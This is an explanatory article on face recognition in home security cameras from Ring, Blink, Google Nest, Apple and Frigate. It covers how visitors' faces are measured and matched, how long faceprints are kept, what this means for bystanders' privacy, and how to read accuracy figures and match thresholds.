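# Face recognition in home security cameras: accuracy, false alerts and the privacy of bystanders

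## What home security cameras detect and whom they record

A home security camera is an internet-connected video camera that a household mounts on an outside wall or places in a room. A video doorbell is the same kind of camera with a doorbell button. Both record when something happens in view and send an alert to an app on the owner's phone. Amazon owns two of the best-known brands, Ring and the cheaper Blink, and Google sells its cameras under the Nest name. Apple has so far mostly supplied software. Its Home app works with other manufacturers' cameras, and its HomeKit Secure Video service analyses and stores their footage.

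The simplest alerts notify the owner that something moved. Many current cameras can also name the person in the alert, which requires the software to measure the face of anyone who comes close enough, whether or not that person knows about the camera. Product names blur the difference between detecting something and identifying someone. Google's "familiar face detection", for instance, is face recognition in the usual technical sense, because it identifies the person.

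### One visit, four levels of detection

Take a courier who parks outside, walks up the path, leaves a parcel on the step and glances at the doorbell.

As the courier comes into view, motion detection registers only that something has moved or given off heat. The phone shows a plain motion alert, which a cat or a swaying branch could also set off. Apple's *View and record video from security cameras in Home on Mac* recommends recording specific kinds of motion instead of any motion. For example, an owner who picks "People" stops getting clips of leaves moving on a tree.

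Person detection classifies the moving shape as a human being but does not identify the person. According to Ring's *Familiar Faces*, a help page for North American customers, the alert reads "Person at Front Door". It would be the same for the courier, a burglar or the owner's mother. Many cameras classify other things in the same way, so the van may set off a vehicle alert and the parcel a package alert. According to Ring's *Setting up Smart Alerts*, package alerts work best with medium-to-large boxes and can miss envelopes and food deliveries.

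When the courier looks up, face detection locates the face in the picture. Owners seldom see this step by itself, but Nest cameras mark the moment in the recorded video whenever they detect a face, according to Google's *Learn about familiar face detection*. The Nest app also has a "Not a face" category for mistakes, which are typically pets, paintings and television screens.

Face recognition software then turns the image of the detected face into a list of numbers, called a faceprint, and compares it with those stored in the home's face library to decide whose face it is. If the owner has labelled this courier, the phone shows something like "Chris at Front Door". The label need not be a real name (Google suggests "mail carrier" as one possibility), so a household can store a profile of a courier without knowing his name.

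The brands differ more when a face has no match. Ring sends "New Face at Front Door" for a clear face that isn't in the library, and a generic "Person" alert when distance, lighting or angle prevents identification. Blink's help page for Known Faces, *AI Feature*, lists only a generic alert for anyone unrecognised, so the same alert can mean a stranger or a friend whose face was in shadow. Google's app asks the owner whether they know the person. Apple's app shows a message that it does not recognise the person.

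Once the owner has switched on face recognition, Ring and Blink automatically add a clearly visible new face to the library as an unnamed profile, which is a stored faceprint of someone the owner has not labelled. This can include a courier whose face matches no existing profile.

Alerts also don't reliably show who was there. If an owner mutes alerts for one person, Ring still saves that person's visits under their name. When several people arrive together, Ring's alert shows only the first labelled face the camera recognises, and a second person arriving a few seconds later doesn't trigger another alert. If the owner's daughter reaches the door just ahead of a courier, the phone shows the daughter's name and the courier appears only in the recording.

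### The owner and the bystanders

The owner is the person who installs the camera and controls its settings. Everyone else it records is a bystander. *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (2026), a study of smart homes, uses a similar definition from earlier work by Yao and colleagues, in which bystanders are people whose data a device collects but who neither own the device nor have meaningful control over it. *Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows Saqib and colleagues in sorting bystanders by their relationship to the owner. Visiting bystanders come to the home, live-in bystanders share it, and uninvolved bystanders, such as neighbours and passers-by, have no dealings with it.

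Residents' control over face recognition depends on the camera's brand. With Ring, only the account owner can set up recognition or manage the face library. Other people with access to the account see the names in alerts but cannot change anything. With Google's Nest cameras, other members of the home in the app may have nearly as much control as the owner. They can open the face library and choose whether to receive familiar face notifications, and they may be able to categorise faces. Children under 13 in the United States cannot open the library or change the settings. A tenant without access to the app has no control over recognition with either brand.

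Visitors, whether friends, relatives, couriers, meter readers or canvassers, have no settings to change. In October 2025 the US senator Edward Markey asked how Ring would obtain consent from the passers-by, delivery workers and guests whose faces its cameras measure. Amazon (2025) replied that customers agree to use the product lawfully, and that a message in the app reminds them that the law may require consent. Markey also asked whether people whom a camera records can have their data deleted, and Amazon said they should contact the device's owner. That may be workable for a family friend, but a courier would have to find out which homes on their route had face recognition switched on and then ask at each one.

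Cleaners, nannies and carers may work for hours in rooms with an indoor camera, far longer than a courier spends in view, and the person who could switch it off is often their employer. *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* treats domestic workers as a critical subgroup for this reason. The earlier studies it reviews found that these workers were often exposed to surveillance devices without the authority to influence how households use them. Like other visitors, they can only ask the household to change how it uses the camera, which is harder when their job depends on the answer.

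Neighbours and passers-by have the least control, and they may not know that the camera exists. The software is also least likely to identify them. Ring says its 2K and 4K cameras recognise faces up to about 3 to 4 metres away, and its 1080p models up to about 2 metres. Someone on the far pavement may well be recorded or set off a person alert, but should usually be too far away for the software to identify. Distance protects people much less in a block of flats, where a neighbour may pass within two metres of the same doorbell several times a day.

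Two recent studies found little in manufacturers' documents or apps that would give bystanders more control. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025), an analysis of English-language privacy policies from major brands, found that when the policies mention bystanders at all, they typically do so in obscure disclaimers that try to shift responsibility to the owner. A study by He and colleagues examined 49 Chinese smart home apps, 36 of which could operate cameras, and found no privacy controls meant for bystanders. These findings don't show how considerately individual owners behave, but they mean that a bystander's control over a camera depends, in practice, on the owner's goodwill and any protection from local law.

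### How recognition reached the mass market

Face recognition in home cameras predates the recent publicity about Ring. Google offered it on the Nest Cam IQ under the first version of its Nest Aware subscription. The company stopped selling that version on 13 July 2023, according to Google's *Learn what you get with a Nest Aware subscription*, so the feature is at least that old.

Apple announced its own face recognition for home cameras in June 2020. AppleInsider's *HomeKit cameras to get smart face recognition, Apple TV integration* described a system that would tell users when someone they had tagged in their Photos app was at the door, with the HomePod speaker announcing the name. According to Apple's *iPhone User Guide*, the faces come from the owner's photo library or from the camera's pictures of recent visitors. A friend tagged in the owner's holiday pictures can therefore be identified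 by name on a first visit, whereas Ring and Blink start from faces that their own cameras have captured.

Facial recognition was already, as Amazon said, "a common feature in smart security cameras" when Ring began to roll out its version, Familiar Faces, in the United States on 9 December 2025. At launch, according to Ring's *Introducing Familiar Faces* (2025), the feature required a 2K or 4K camera and the Premium subscription, and its directory could hold up to 50 people. Ring's examples of people to add included family members, neighbours and regular delivery drivers.

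The United Kingdom followed in April 2026. *Your Ring doorbell just unlocked a clever upgrade* (Brown, 2026) reported on 18 April that the feature was available that day, and Amazon's British announcement extended it to selected HD models as well as higher-resolution ones. The current North American help page lists thirteen compatible 1080p models, including several older doorbells. A camera that has been on a wall for years, and could at best detect that someone was there, may now be naming people after a change in software and subscription, and visitors could not tell this from its appearance.

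Blink came next with Known Faces. *Blink Banks on AI Subscriptions to Deepen Engagement*, from the market research firm Parks Associates, described the feature as planned. Blink now lists it as available, though it is still in beta testing and is reaching accounts gradually.

The newest hardware is the Apple Home Collection, a range of devices that Apple developed with LG and Schneider Electric and announced on 13 October 2026. TechSpot's *New Apple Home Collection includes smart cameras, door lock, and thermostats* (2026) listed a wired LG video doorbell at $230 and three LG cameras at $200 to $400, with sales due to start in December in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Pre-orders for the doorbell and two of the cameras opened on 13 November, as Holt had reported the day before in *Pre-orders for some Apple Home Collection devices will open November 13* (2026). The cameras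 integrate fully with iCloud+, Apple's paid storage service, so they will presumably work with the face recognition already in the Home app. Apple is also developing its own security camera, and MacRumors' *Apple Home* carries an October report that it will arrive in 2027.

### Defaults, subscriptions and regions

Motion alerts are the basic function of these cameras, and companies differ in which other features they charge for. Google includes motion and person alerts without a subscription on its current Nest models, but its older Nest Cam Indoor and Outdoor need a paid plan for person alerts. Ring charges for person alerts on all its cameras, and the owner has to enable them. In the United Kingdom, the cheapest Ring plan with person alerts costs £4.99 a month for one device, while the plan with Familiar Faces costs £15.99 a month and covers every Ring device at one address, according to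 GB News' *Amazon brings Ring's best features to a much more affordable video doorbell*. Apple requires an iCloud+ subscription for HomeKit Secure Video. The 50GB plan supports one camera, the 200GB plan supports five, and plans of 2TB or more have no limit, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27 Home App*.

Recognition itself sits behind a subscription at all four companies.

| Function | Is it on from the start? | Subscription | Where the company offers it |
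|---|---|---|---|
| Ring Familiar Faces | No | Ring Pro, a Ring trial, Virtual Security Guard or the Pro Intelligence add-on in North America; Ring Pro or Pro Intelligence in the UK | United States and Canada, except Illinois, Texas, Portland (Oregon) and Quebec; also the UK, Ireland, France, Spain, Italy, the Netherlands and Germany |
| Blink Known Faces (beta) | No | Basic AI ($6.99 a month in the US) or Plus AI ($19.99) | United States, Canada and UK, with the same four exceptions |
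| Google familiar face detection | The owner can turn it on during set-up, and on or off for each camera later | Google Home Premium, Standard ($10 a month in the US) or Advanced | Not in Illinois |
| Apple Face Recognition | No, the owner turns it on in the Home app | iCloud+ | Apple's guide names no excluded places |

Keeping face recognition off by default gives bystanders some protection, but not much. Ring's app offers owners Familiar Faces when they set up an eligible device, and one master switch turns it on for every eligible camera in the home, including any bought later. The owner then has to exclude cameras one at a time. Blink's switch also covers all supported cameras at first, but the owner has to decide separately whether to use the feature on each new camera. TechRadar's article on the British launch, *Who goes there?*, confirms that Ring owners there have to turn the feature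 on themselves.

The exclusions stem from local laws, but they differ between companies. Google excludes only Illinois, so a household in Houston can get named alerts from a Nest camera but not from a Ring or Blink camera.

Buyers should also check the help page for their own country. The North American page for Familiar Faces lists only the United States and Canada as places where the feature is available, so a reader in Britain or Germany could wrongly conclude that Ring doorbells there cannot recognise faces. Ring's British plans page lists the seven European countries that also have the feature. The required subscription was called Premium in Ring's American launch announcement and is called Pro on the current page.

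## How a camera turns motion into a named alert

Ring, Blink, Google and Apple explain what their alerts mean but publish little about the software behind them. The clearest public account of the whole process is *Face Recognition*, part of the manual for Frigate, a free program that records and analyses camera footage on a computer in the owner's home. It lists the steps in order, with the default setting for each. Nothing in the larger companies' help pages conflicts with that order, although their models and settings will differ.

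### From movement to a usable face

Most battery-powered cameras first detect motion with a passive infrared sensor, which measures the heat radiating from different zones of the view. A warm body moving from one zone to the next changes the readings. The sensor needs very little power, so the camera can leave its video circuits off until the readings change. A camera on mains power can run its video continuously. Its software usually compares each frame with earlier ones and registers motion when enough pixels have changed. Headlights, rain and moving shadows are more likely to trigger pixel comparison than heat sensing, though a car with a warm engine can trigger either.

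Next, a neural network searches the frames for people. A neural network is a program that learns from examples. Engineers adjust its internal numbers until it labels a large set of training pictures correctly. For each object it finds, the network outputs a box around the object, a label such as "person" or "dog", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software ignores anything below a set score. In an invented example, a coat on a washing line scores 0.35 as a person and someone walking up the path scores 0.92. A cut-off of 0.6 would keep the walker and discard the coat. A lower cut-off would find more people in poor light but also cause more false alerts.

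Frigate starts searching for a face only after it has detected a person. By default, its standalone face detector must then produce a separate confidence score of at least 0.7, and the face must cover at least 750 pixels, or roughly 27 by 27. Many visitors go unnamed at this stage because they wear a hood, look down at a parcel or stay by the gate. A face covers fewer pixels the further it is from the lens, which would explain why Ring's 1080p cameras have a shorter recognition range than its 2K and 4K models. Frigate users can raise the minimum size to skip distant faces.

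The detected face may be tilted, and its size depends on how close the visitor stood, so the software has to standardise its angle and size. BrightBlur's *Recognition Pipeline*, the documentation for a program that finds and recognises faces in images, describes a method that uses five landmarks: the two eyes, the tip of the nose and the two corners of the mouth. The program rotates and resizes the picture so that these points line up with a template, producing a square image of 112 by 112 pixels. It scales height and width by the same factor, which preserves the face's proportions.

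Because the square has a fixed size, a very large face shrinks to fit it, and enlarging a small one adds no detail. A higher-resolution camera therefore helps less once the visitor is close. Frigate's developers say that motion blur and heavy video compression do much more harm than low resolution.

### The faceprint and the match threshold

Another neural network converts the square into a faceprint, which is a list of numbers. Frigate offers two such networks. FaceNet runs on an ordinary processor, while ArcFace is larger and more accurate but needs a graphics processor or similar chip. Engineers train these networks on photographs of many people until two pictures of the same person produce similar lists and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. The individual numbers don't correspond to anything as simple as the width of a nose. The method also works on people who weren't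 in the training photographs, so an owner can add a friend from a few pictures without retraining the network.

SecureGate's *Face Recognition*, the developer documentation for a commercial recognition system, describes a version of ArcFace that outputs 512 numbers per face. Software can treat a list like that as an arrow pointing in some direction, and judge how alike two faces are from the angle between their arrows. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

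similarity(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here a and b are the two faceprints, n is how many numbers each contains, and ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ². The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a faceprint had only three numbers and a household's library held three profiles. Chris, the courier, comes on Monday, and the system computes the faceprint (0.60, 0.00, 0.80). A canvasser the camera has never recorded comes on Tuesday, and the system computes (0.00, 0.80, 0.60).

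| Stored profile | Stored faceprint | Similarity to Monday's visitor | Similarity to Tuesday's visitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris | (0.48, 0.36, 0.80) | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Priya | (0.80, 0.60, 0.00) | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Unnamed profile | (0.00, −0.60, 0.80) | 0.64 | 0.00 |

For Monday's visitor and Chris's stored faceprint, the top of the formula is (0.60 × 0.48) + (0.00 × 0.36) + (0.80 × 0.80) = 0.928. Every list in the example has a length of 1, so the division changes nothing and the similarity is about 0.93.

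If the match threshold is 0.80, Monday's best score of 0.93 is above it, so the phone shows Chris's name. Tuesday's best score of 0.77 is below it, so the canvasser counts as unknown. With a threshold of 0.75, the phone would have identified the canvasser as Chris, and with a threshold of 0.95, the software would have failed to recognise Chris. Any threshold between 0.77 and 0.93 gets both visits right. Over thousands of real visits, however, the scores for the same person and for different people overlap, so any threshold produces some wrong names or missed recognitions.

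Similarity scores depend on the neural network and on how the software scales them, so a score of 0.93 does not mean a 93% chance that the match is correct, and thresholds from different products aren't comparable. SecureGate sets its default threshold at 0.6 and recommends that someone review any match between 0.5 and 0.7. Frigate labels a face unknown if it scores 0.8 or less and names it only if it scores at least 0.9. Between those scores, the software has a candidate but does not name anyone. Users can change both figures. The face recognition help pages for Ring, Blink and Google describe no such setting, so each company apparently chooses the balance between wrong names and missed recognitions for every home.

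Frigate runs recognition on many frames while a person is in view and gives more weight to larger, closer faces. If five frames produce Tom, Tom, Sam, Tom and Tom, the result is Tom. A very high score in one frame is not enough for a name if the other frames don't match it. By default, Frigate also lowers the confidence score of blurry faces. It analyses the live video instead of the finished recording so that a name can be ready before the notification goes out. Blink says its alerts arrive slightly later when recognition is on, because the software tries to identify the face before sending anything.

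### Why the software has to measure strangers

Even if an owner wants the camera to recognise only people who live in the house and have agreed to it, the software has to measure the face of everyone else who comes close enough. It can reject a cat at the person-detection step, and a distant figure at the face-detection step, without computing anything about identity. But it can tell that a clear, close face is a stranger's only by computing the faceprint and comparing it with those in the library. If the library holds 50 people, the software labels a canvasser "unknown" only after comparing the canvasser's faceprint with all 50 and finding no match.

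Where the law requires visitors' consent, an owner who waits for a "New Face" alert before asking would be too late, because the software has to measure the face before it can send that alert.

A home camera compares faces only with the household's own library, so it can't name a burglar whom nobody there has labelled. Consumer Reports' *Facial Recognition Is Coming to Your Neighborhood Through Home Security Cameras* contrasts home cameras with Clearview AI, a company that identifies people from a database of billions of face images, many of them from the internet. A home camera can still detect that the same unknown person has come back if the system kept the first faceprint.

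### Unnamed profiles, naming and merging

Once Ring or Blink has stored an unnamed profile, its software compares later faces with that profile as well as the named ones. Suppose the canvasser returns a week later and the software computes the faceprint (0.00, 0.96, 0.28). Its similarity to the faceprint from the first visit is (0.80 × 0.96) + (0.60 × 0.28), or about 0.94, and its similarity to Chris's is only 0.57, so the software files the new sighting under the canvasser's existing profile.

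Neither company publishes its exact method for grouping faces, but their deletion rules depend on some form of grouping. Ring and Blink each delete an unnamed face if their cameras do not recognise it again within 30 days. Each recognised visit restarts that period, so a postal worker who comes every weekday can stay in the library for years without the owner ever naming them.

One grouping error gives the same person two profiles. If the canvasser comes back in sunglasses, the new faceprint may fall below the threshold for matching the existing profile, so the software creates another. In Ring's app, the owner can merge the two by giving the second the same name as the first, and Ring then keeps the images that work best for recognition. Blink's app asks the owner to confirm that both profiles are the same person and preserves the video history of each. In Google's apps, the owner selects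 the duplicates and taps a merge button.

The opposite mistake puts two people's pictures into one profile. Ring users can select the wrong pictures, tap "This is not" followed by the person's name, and then move or delete them. Google's Home app offers something similar. Removing wrong pictures matters because each one can cause the software to add more of the wrong person's visits to the profile. If Frigate keeps identifying a delivery driver as the owner, its manual recommends leaving the driver as unknown and giving the software clearer, more varied pictures of the owner. It advises against filing the driver's pictures under the owner's name or creating a profile for the driver.

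The software has already measured a person's face by the time the owner names them. Naming adds a label to the existing profile and, with Ring and Blink, exempts it from the 30-day rule. Apple lets owners name people from a list of recent visitors. Controller for HomeKit's *Weekly Roundup* describes this as a list of every visitor the software could not identify, where the owner can add a name and choose whether that person triggers notifications. According to Apple's user guide, people wearing face masks don't appear in the list.

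The pictures in a profile also change over time. 9to5Google reported in early 2026 that Google had begun filtering blurry and incomplete shots out of its face library. According to Android Authority, an update that June also made the library automatically save the most recent and accurate examples. The software therefore keeps a regular visitor's profile current even if the owner hasn't opened the library since adding the name.

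Deleting a visitor's profile does not stop a Ring camera from measuring their face again. Ring says that deletion permanently removes the profile, its facial recognition information and the images used for recognition, but that the person will go back into the library as a New Face if they reappear. Without the faceprint, the software can't recognize them as someone the owner removed. To skip one person, it would have to keep their faceprint and check every arriving face against it. Muting someone's alerts doesn't stop the measuring either, because it leaves the profile in place. The only dependable way to stop a Ring camera from measuring a regular visitor is to turn recognition off on the cameras the visitor passes.

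Deleting a name also does not delete the recordings. On a Blink system, the videos remain, and the app replaces the deleted name with "Person" on past events.

Blink counts both named and unnamed profiles towards its limit of 50. Ring's app has the same limit and prompts the owner to delete existing profiles when the library is full. A doorbell on a shared landing or a busy pavement could reach that limit with profiles of people the owner has never met.

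### Ring's alert rules

The result of the comparison, together with the owner's settings, determines what appears on the phone. Ring distinguishes four situations:

| What the software has found | Alert on the phone | What the app keeps |
|---|---|---|
| A named person with alerts on | "Chris at Front Door" | The video, with the name |
| A named person with alerts off | Normally none | The video, with the name |
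| A clear face without a name | "New Face at Front Door" | The video, marked as a New Face |
| A person whose face is too far away, badly lit or at a bad angle | A generic "Person" alert | The video, without a name |

Ring appears to use "new" to mean unnamed, because its New Faces tab contains the people the owner has not labelled yet. A postal worker could presumably still be a New Face on a twentieth visit. An owner who takes the alert to mean a first-time visitor may worry for no reason.

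If an owner has muted alerts for a teenage son and he comes home with his hood up, Ring may still send a "Person" alert, as its help page acknowledges. A more serious error would be mistaking a stranger for the son, because Ring would then send no alert and only save a recording under the son's name. Ring advises owners to keep alerts on for everyone so that they don't miss important events, but this somewhat defeats the feature's purpose of reducing notifications.

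Turning on Familiar Faces also turns on Smart Alerts, Ring's system for classifying what moved, but turning Familiar Faces off leaves the Smart Alerts settings unchanged. While Familiar Faces is on, an owner can switch off person alerts and get no notifications on the phone, but the camera will still recognise people and add their names to the video history.

Apart from the missing "New Face" alert, Blink's rules are similar, and its software can recognise up to five people in one event.

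Camera systems also use the name outside the alert. Ring owners can filter their video history by person, and names appear in the written descriptions that Ring's software produces for each clip. Since May, a named person can also trigger other devices in a Google Home household, according to the product's release notes (Google, 2026). Google gives the example of an automation that starts when "Luke gets out of car".

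### Recognition when the face is hidden

Google's software may still name someone whose face is not visible, where Ring and Blink would send only a generic alert. According to Google's help page, familiar face detection then uses "additional signals", including body size and clothing colour. Chrome Unboxed gave the example of a family member whose face is temporarily out of the camera's view. Android Authority reported that the use of clothing was limited to Advanced plan subscribers, but that limit isn't on the help page, so households on the cheaper Standard plan can't tell from the page whether they have the feature.

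Google does not explain how it combines these signals. The software most likely links them to a face it has already recognised. If the camera identifies Priya by her face as she leaves in a red coat at eight, then someone of the same build in a red coat who walks up the path at nine, head down, is probably Priya. The software would have to update its description of her clothing whenever she changed outfits.

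A name based on clothing is weaker evidence of identity than one based on a face. A camera could easily confuse two couriers of similar build in the same company jacket, and Google's help page describes nothing in the alert that would show the owner whether the name came from the person's face or from their build and clothing. Visitors may no longer be able to avoid recognition by looking away from the lens. Newer Nest cameras also store a partial description of a person's body and clothes along with the face data.

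### Where the faceprints are and how long they last

Some systems compare faces on a company's servers ("in the cloud"), and others on a device in the house. Where this happens affects who could read the faceprints and which other privacy features an owner can use.

| System | Where the comparison happens | Where the faceprints are | Who holds the encryption keys | Unnamed profiles | Named profiles |
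|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | Cloud | Cloud | Presumably Ring, whose servers have to read them | Expire after 30 days without recognition | Expire with the whole library after 180 days in which the cameras recognise nobody |
| Blink | Presumably the cloud | Cloud | Presumably Blink | Expire after 30 days without recognition | Expire after 180 days without recognition |
| Older Nest cameras, set up in the Nest app | Google's help page does not say | Cloud | Google's help page does not say | No stated limit | No stated limit |
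| Newer Nest cameras, set up in the Google Home app | Apparently on the camera | The camera's internal memory | Google's help page does not say | No stated limit | No stated limit |
| Walmart's onn cameras | Presumably the cloud | Cloud | Google's help page does not say | No stated limit | No stated limit |
| Apple Home | A home hub | iCloud, with end-to-end encryption | The household's Apple devices | No stated limit | No stated limit |
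| Frigate | The owner's computer | The owner's computer | No company; the owner secures the computer | Up to 200 saved face images by default | Until the owner deletes them |

Nearly all these companies say they encrypt face data, but who can read it depends on who has the key. Ring (2025) told the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, that its face recognition happens in the cloud and that it encrypts the data both in storage and in transit. That should keep the data from a thief who copies a disk or intercepts the connection. Ring's own systems can still read the faceprints, because they have to compare them, and this matters if staff or the police seek access. Ring also said that it does not use the biometric data from Familiar Faces to train its models. Amazon's later letter to Senator Markey made an exception for limited sets of data from people who had expressly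 agreed, such as participants in beta trials.

Ring is changing how it encrypts video. Ring's *Throw Away the Key Encryption* (2026), a technical paper from August, describes a system in which each camera's encryption keys change every five minutes and Ring deletes its copy of each key after 24 hours. During those 24 hours, Ring's servers can decrypt the video for features the owner has switched on. After that, the owner's app has to supply the key again, for instance so the servers can prepare an old clip for playback. Amazon said it would introduce the system gradually from September and eventually make it the default for all Ring customers.

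The title "Throw Away the Key" could mislead an owner about faceprints. The paper describes video encryption, while Ring keeps faceprints for the longer periods listed on the Familiar Faces help page. When Ring deletes the key to Tuesday's video on Wednesday, it still keeps the canvasser's faceprint for another 29 days.

Familiar Faces does not work with Ring's optional end-to-end encryption. Only the owner's phones, tablets and browsers hold the keys, so Ring's servers cannot decrypt the video they store or analyze the faces in it. Encryption also disables video search, written descriptions, shared users and cloud-based Smart Alerts. Ring's *Using legacy video end-to-end encryption (E2EE)*, a help page for a version Ring has since replaced, also listed person detection as unavailable. Consumer Reports warned that the trade-off might not be worth it for some owners. The setting applies to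 each camera separately, so a household could keep recognition on the front doorbell and use end-to-end encryption in the living room, as long as the indoor camera supports it, which some older models don't.

Apple's system combines recognition with end-to-end encryption by analysing the video at home. According to Apple's *HomeKit camera security*, the camera only has to detect motion. It then sends the clip over the local network to a home hub, which is a HomePod speaker or an Apple TV box. The hub decrypts the video, analyses it and compares any faces with the household's face data. If it finds something significant, it encrypts the clip with a new key and uploads it to iCloud. iCloud also stores the names and face images with end-to-end encryption, so Apple cannot read them.

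The new LG cameras in the Apple Home Collection should fit the same pattern. Tsai (2026), in *Apple Home Collection*, quotes Apple's announcement that the cameras use end-to-end encryption in Apple Home and need no separate app or account.

Where Google stores face data depends on the camera model. Google says that older Nest cameras store it in the cloud, where Google does not access it, and that newer ones keep it in non-removable internal memory. For the newer models, the cloud plays some part in what Google calls "cleanup" but does not store the face data. Walmart's onn cameras also work with the Google Home app but keep face data in the cloud. A buyer who has read about Google's local storage could easily assume that it applies to every camera in the app.

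A camera that recognises faces locally may still store its video in the cloud. Consumer Reports compared where brands do each in an overview that predates face recognition on Ring and Blink cameras. It listed Google Nest among the brands that recognise faces locally but store video in the cloud. Eufy was the only brand listed that could do both locally, though its owners can choose to store video in the cloud.

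Frigate also does both at home. It needs the internet once, to download its neural networks, and can then recognise faces offline. The owner has to supply a computer with a suitable processor, switch the feature on and build up the library by hand, preferably with 20 to 30 varied pictures per person. No company receives a visitor's faceprint, but the software still measures the visitor's face and saves face images from its recognition attempts so that the owner can use them to improve the library. Frigate limits these images by number rather than by age, so how long it keeps each one probably depends on how busy the door is.

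Ring's public account of how long it keeps face profiles has changed. In early November 2025, Ring told the Electronic Frontier Foundation that the deletion of unnamed profiles depended on the owner's video storage period, which could be 30 to 180 days. Later that month, Amazon said that unnamed faces were deleted after 30 days and named ones stayed until the customer deleted them. The current help page lists the same 30-day period for unnamed faces and adds a 180-day limit for the whole library.

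That limit protects individual visitors less than it seems to, because Ring deletes the library only if its cameras recognise no one in it for 180 days. In an occupied house they will recognise a resident almost every day, so the named profile of a cleaner who left three years ago can remain until the owner removes it. Blink's wording, "180 days of no recognition", leaves it unclear whether the period applies to each person or to the whole library.

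Apple and Google state no automatic limit in their help pages on how long faces are stored. Apple's Home app offers a ten-day recording history, so a face image the owner has named may outlast the video it came from by years.

Turning off face recognition does not delete the stored face profiles. Ring keeps them until 180 days after the last recognition, whether or not the owner still has a subscription. Blink removes unnamed profiles after 30 days and named ones after 180. If the owner turns the feature back on before then, recognition resumes without anyone having to enrol again. An owner who wants the faceprints gone sooner has to delete the profiles as well as turn off the feature.

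## How accurate the recognition is and how to read accuracy figures

Recognition software can give someone the wrong name or fail to name a person whose face it has stored. An accuracy percentage usually describes only one of these errors, and it depends heavily on whose faces the testers used and how clear the pictures were.

### Wrong names, missed recognitions and the match threshold

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that tests face recognition software from companies around the world, measures wrong names and missed recognitions on different groups of people. Put in terms of a home camera, the definitions in NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) are:

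wrong-name rate = visits by people not in the library that produce a name ÷ all visits by people not in the library

missed-recognition rate = visits by people in the library that do not produce the right name ÷ all visits by people in the library

The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that the software wrongly declares a match. If a home system stores 50 people, it makes 50 comparisons for each stranger, so a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 leads to far more than one wrong name per 1,000 strangers.

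This invented example shows how moving the match threshold changes both errors for a camera that records 400 visits by stored people and 600 by strangers:

| Match threshold | Strangers who get a name | Stored people the software misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 30 of 600 (5%) | 4 of 400 (1%) |
| 0.80 | 6 of 600 (1%) | 20 of 400 (5%) |
| 0.90 | 0 of 600 | 80 of 400 (20%) |

A company could truthfully advertise "99%" based on either of the top two rows. At a threshold of 0.70, the software recognises 99% of stored people, and at 0.80 it correctly leaves 99% of strangers unnamed. Clearer pictures or a better neural network can reduce both errors, but moving the threshold reduces one only by increasing the other.

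A dispute over Rekognition, a face recognition service that Amazon sells to other organisations, shows how much the threshold setting matters. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran pictures of members of Congress through the service at its default threshold of 80% and got false matches to police mugshots for 28 of them. Amazon objected that its documentation recommended 99% for law enforcement, and the ACLU answered that a system with such a default was dangerous in itself. An error rate should therefore be given with the threshold used, and for a home camera the relevant threshold is the manufacturer's default.

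### Why strangers matter so much

In some tests, the software searches only for people who are in the library. Researchers call this a closed-set problem, and the software can solve it by always choosing the most similar face. A front door presents an open-set problem, because most of the different people who come into view are not in the library and the software should not name them.

NIST publishes accuracy figures with and without a threshold. The figures without one, its rank-based results, suit police investigators, who look through a list of the most similar faces and reject the wrong ones. Without a threshold, the software returns candidates for every stranger, so the wrong-name rate is 100%. Only the results with a threshold are relevant to a doorbell, because they suit automated uses, where nobody checks the match before the system acts on it.

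The widely quoted accuracy figure of 99.95% can be misread in the same way. Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025), in *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores*, report that the best models now reach accuracy as high as this in standardised evaluations. It would correspond to a missed-recognition rate of 0.05%, but an owner can't tell from that figure alone how often a camera will label a stranger with somebody else's name.

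The number of strangers also affects how far an owner can trust a named alert. At the 0.80 threshold in the invented example, the phone shows 380 right names and 6 wrong ones, so fewer than 2% of named alerts are wrong. If the camera faced a busy pavement and captured 6,000 strangers, the phone would show 60 wrong names and the same 380 right ones. About one named alert in seven would then be wrong, even with the same software and error rates.

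NIST draws a similar contrast between boarding an aircraft, where almost everyone is in the library, and checking a stadium crowd against a watchlist, where almost nobody is. A doorbell at the end of a long private drive is closer to the first case, and one that opens onto a shopping street is closer to the second. Canmetin and colleagues cite an independent review of the London police's early trials of live face recognition, in which the reviewers could confirm only eight of 42 matches as correct. The other 34 were not necessarily wrong, and the software has improved since, but such results are to be expected when nearly every face belongs to a stranger.

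### An illustrative calculation of wrong names

The chance that a stranger gets a wrong name depends on the false match rate and the number of stored people:

chance of a wrong name = 1 − (1 − false match rate)ᴺ

N is the number of people in the library. The term in brackets is the chance that one comparison correctly finds no match, and raising it to the power N gives the chance that all N comparisons do. With 50 stored people and a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%.

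The table applies the formula to a home that 20 strangers approach each day. The figures are illustrative and don't describe any particular camera.

| False match rate | Wrong names with 10 stored people | Wrong names with 50 stored people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About one every 5 days | About one a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | About one every 50 days | About one every 10 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | About one every 500 days | About one every 100 days |

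Even a false match rate that sounds excellent can produce annoying errors every day, though keeping fewer faces in the library reduces them considerably. If the software wrongly matches a stranger to an unnamed profile, the phone doesn't show a wrong name, but the visit can be filed under another stranger's profile.

The calculation assumes that the comparisons are independent, which isn't true for families. Testers normally estimate the false match rate from unrelated people, but a home library consists largely of relatives, whose brothers, sisters and cousins come to visit. Suppose a visitor resembles her sister, who is in the library, closely enough to have a 1 in 10 chance of matching her, and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching each of the other 49 people. Her chance of getting a wrong name is about 10%, nearly all of it from the comparison with her sister. If the library contains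 two of her sisters, she may well match both.

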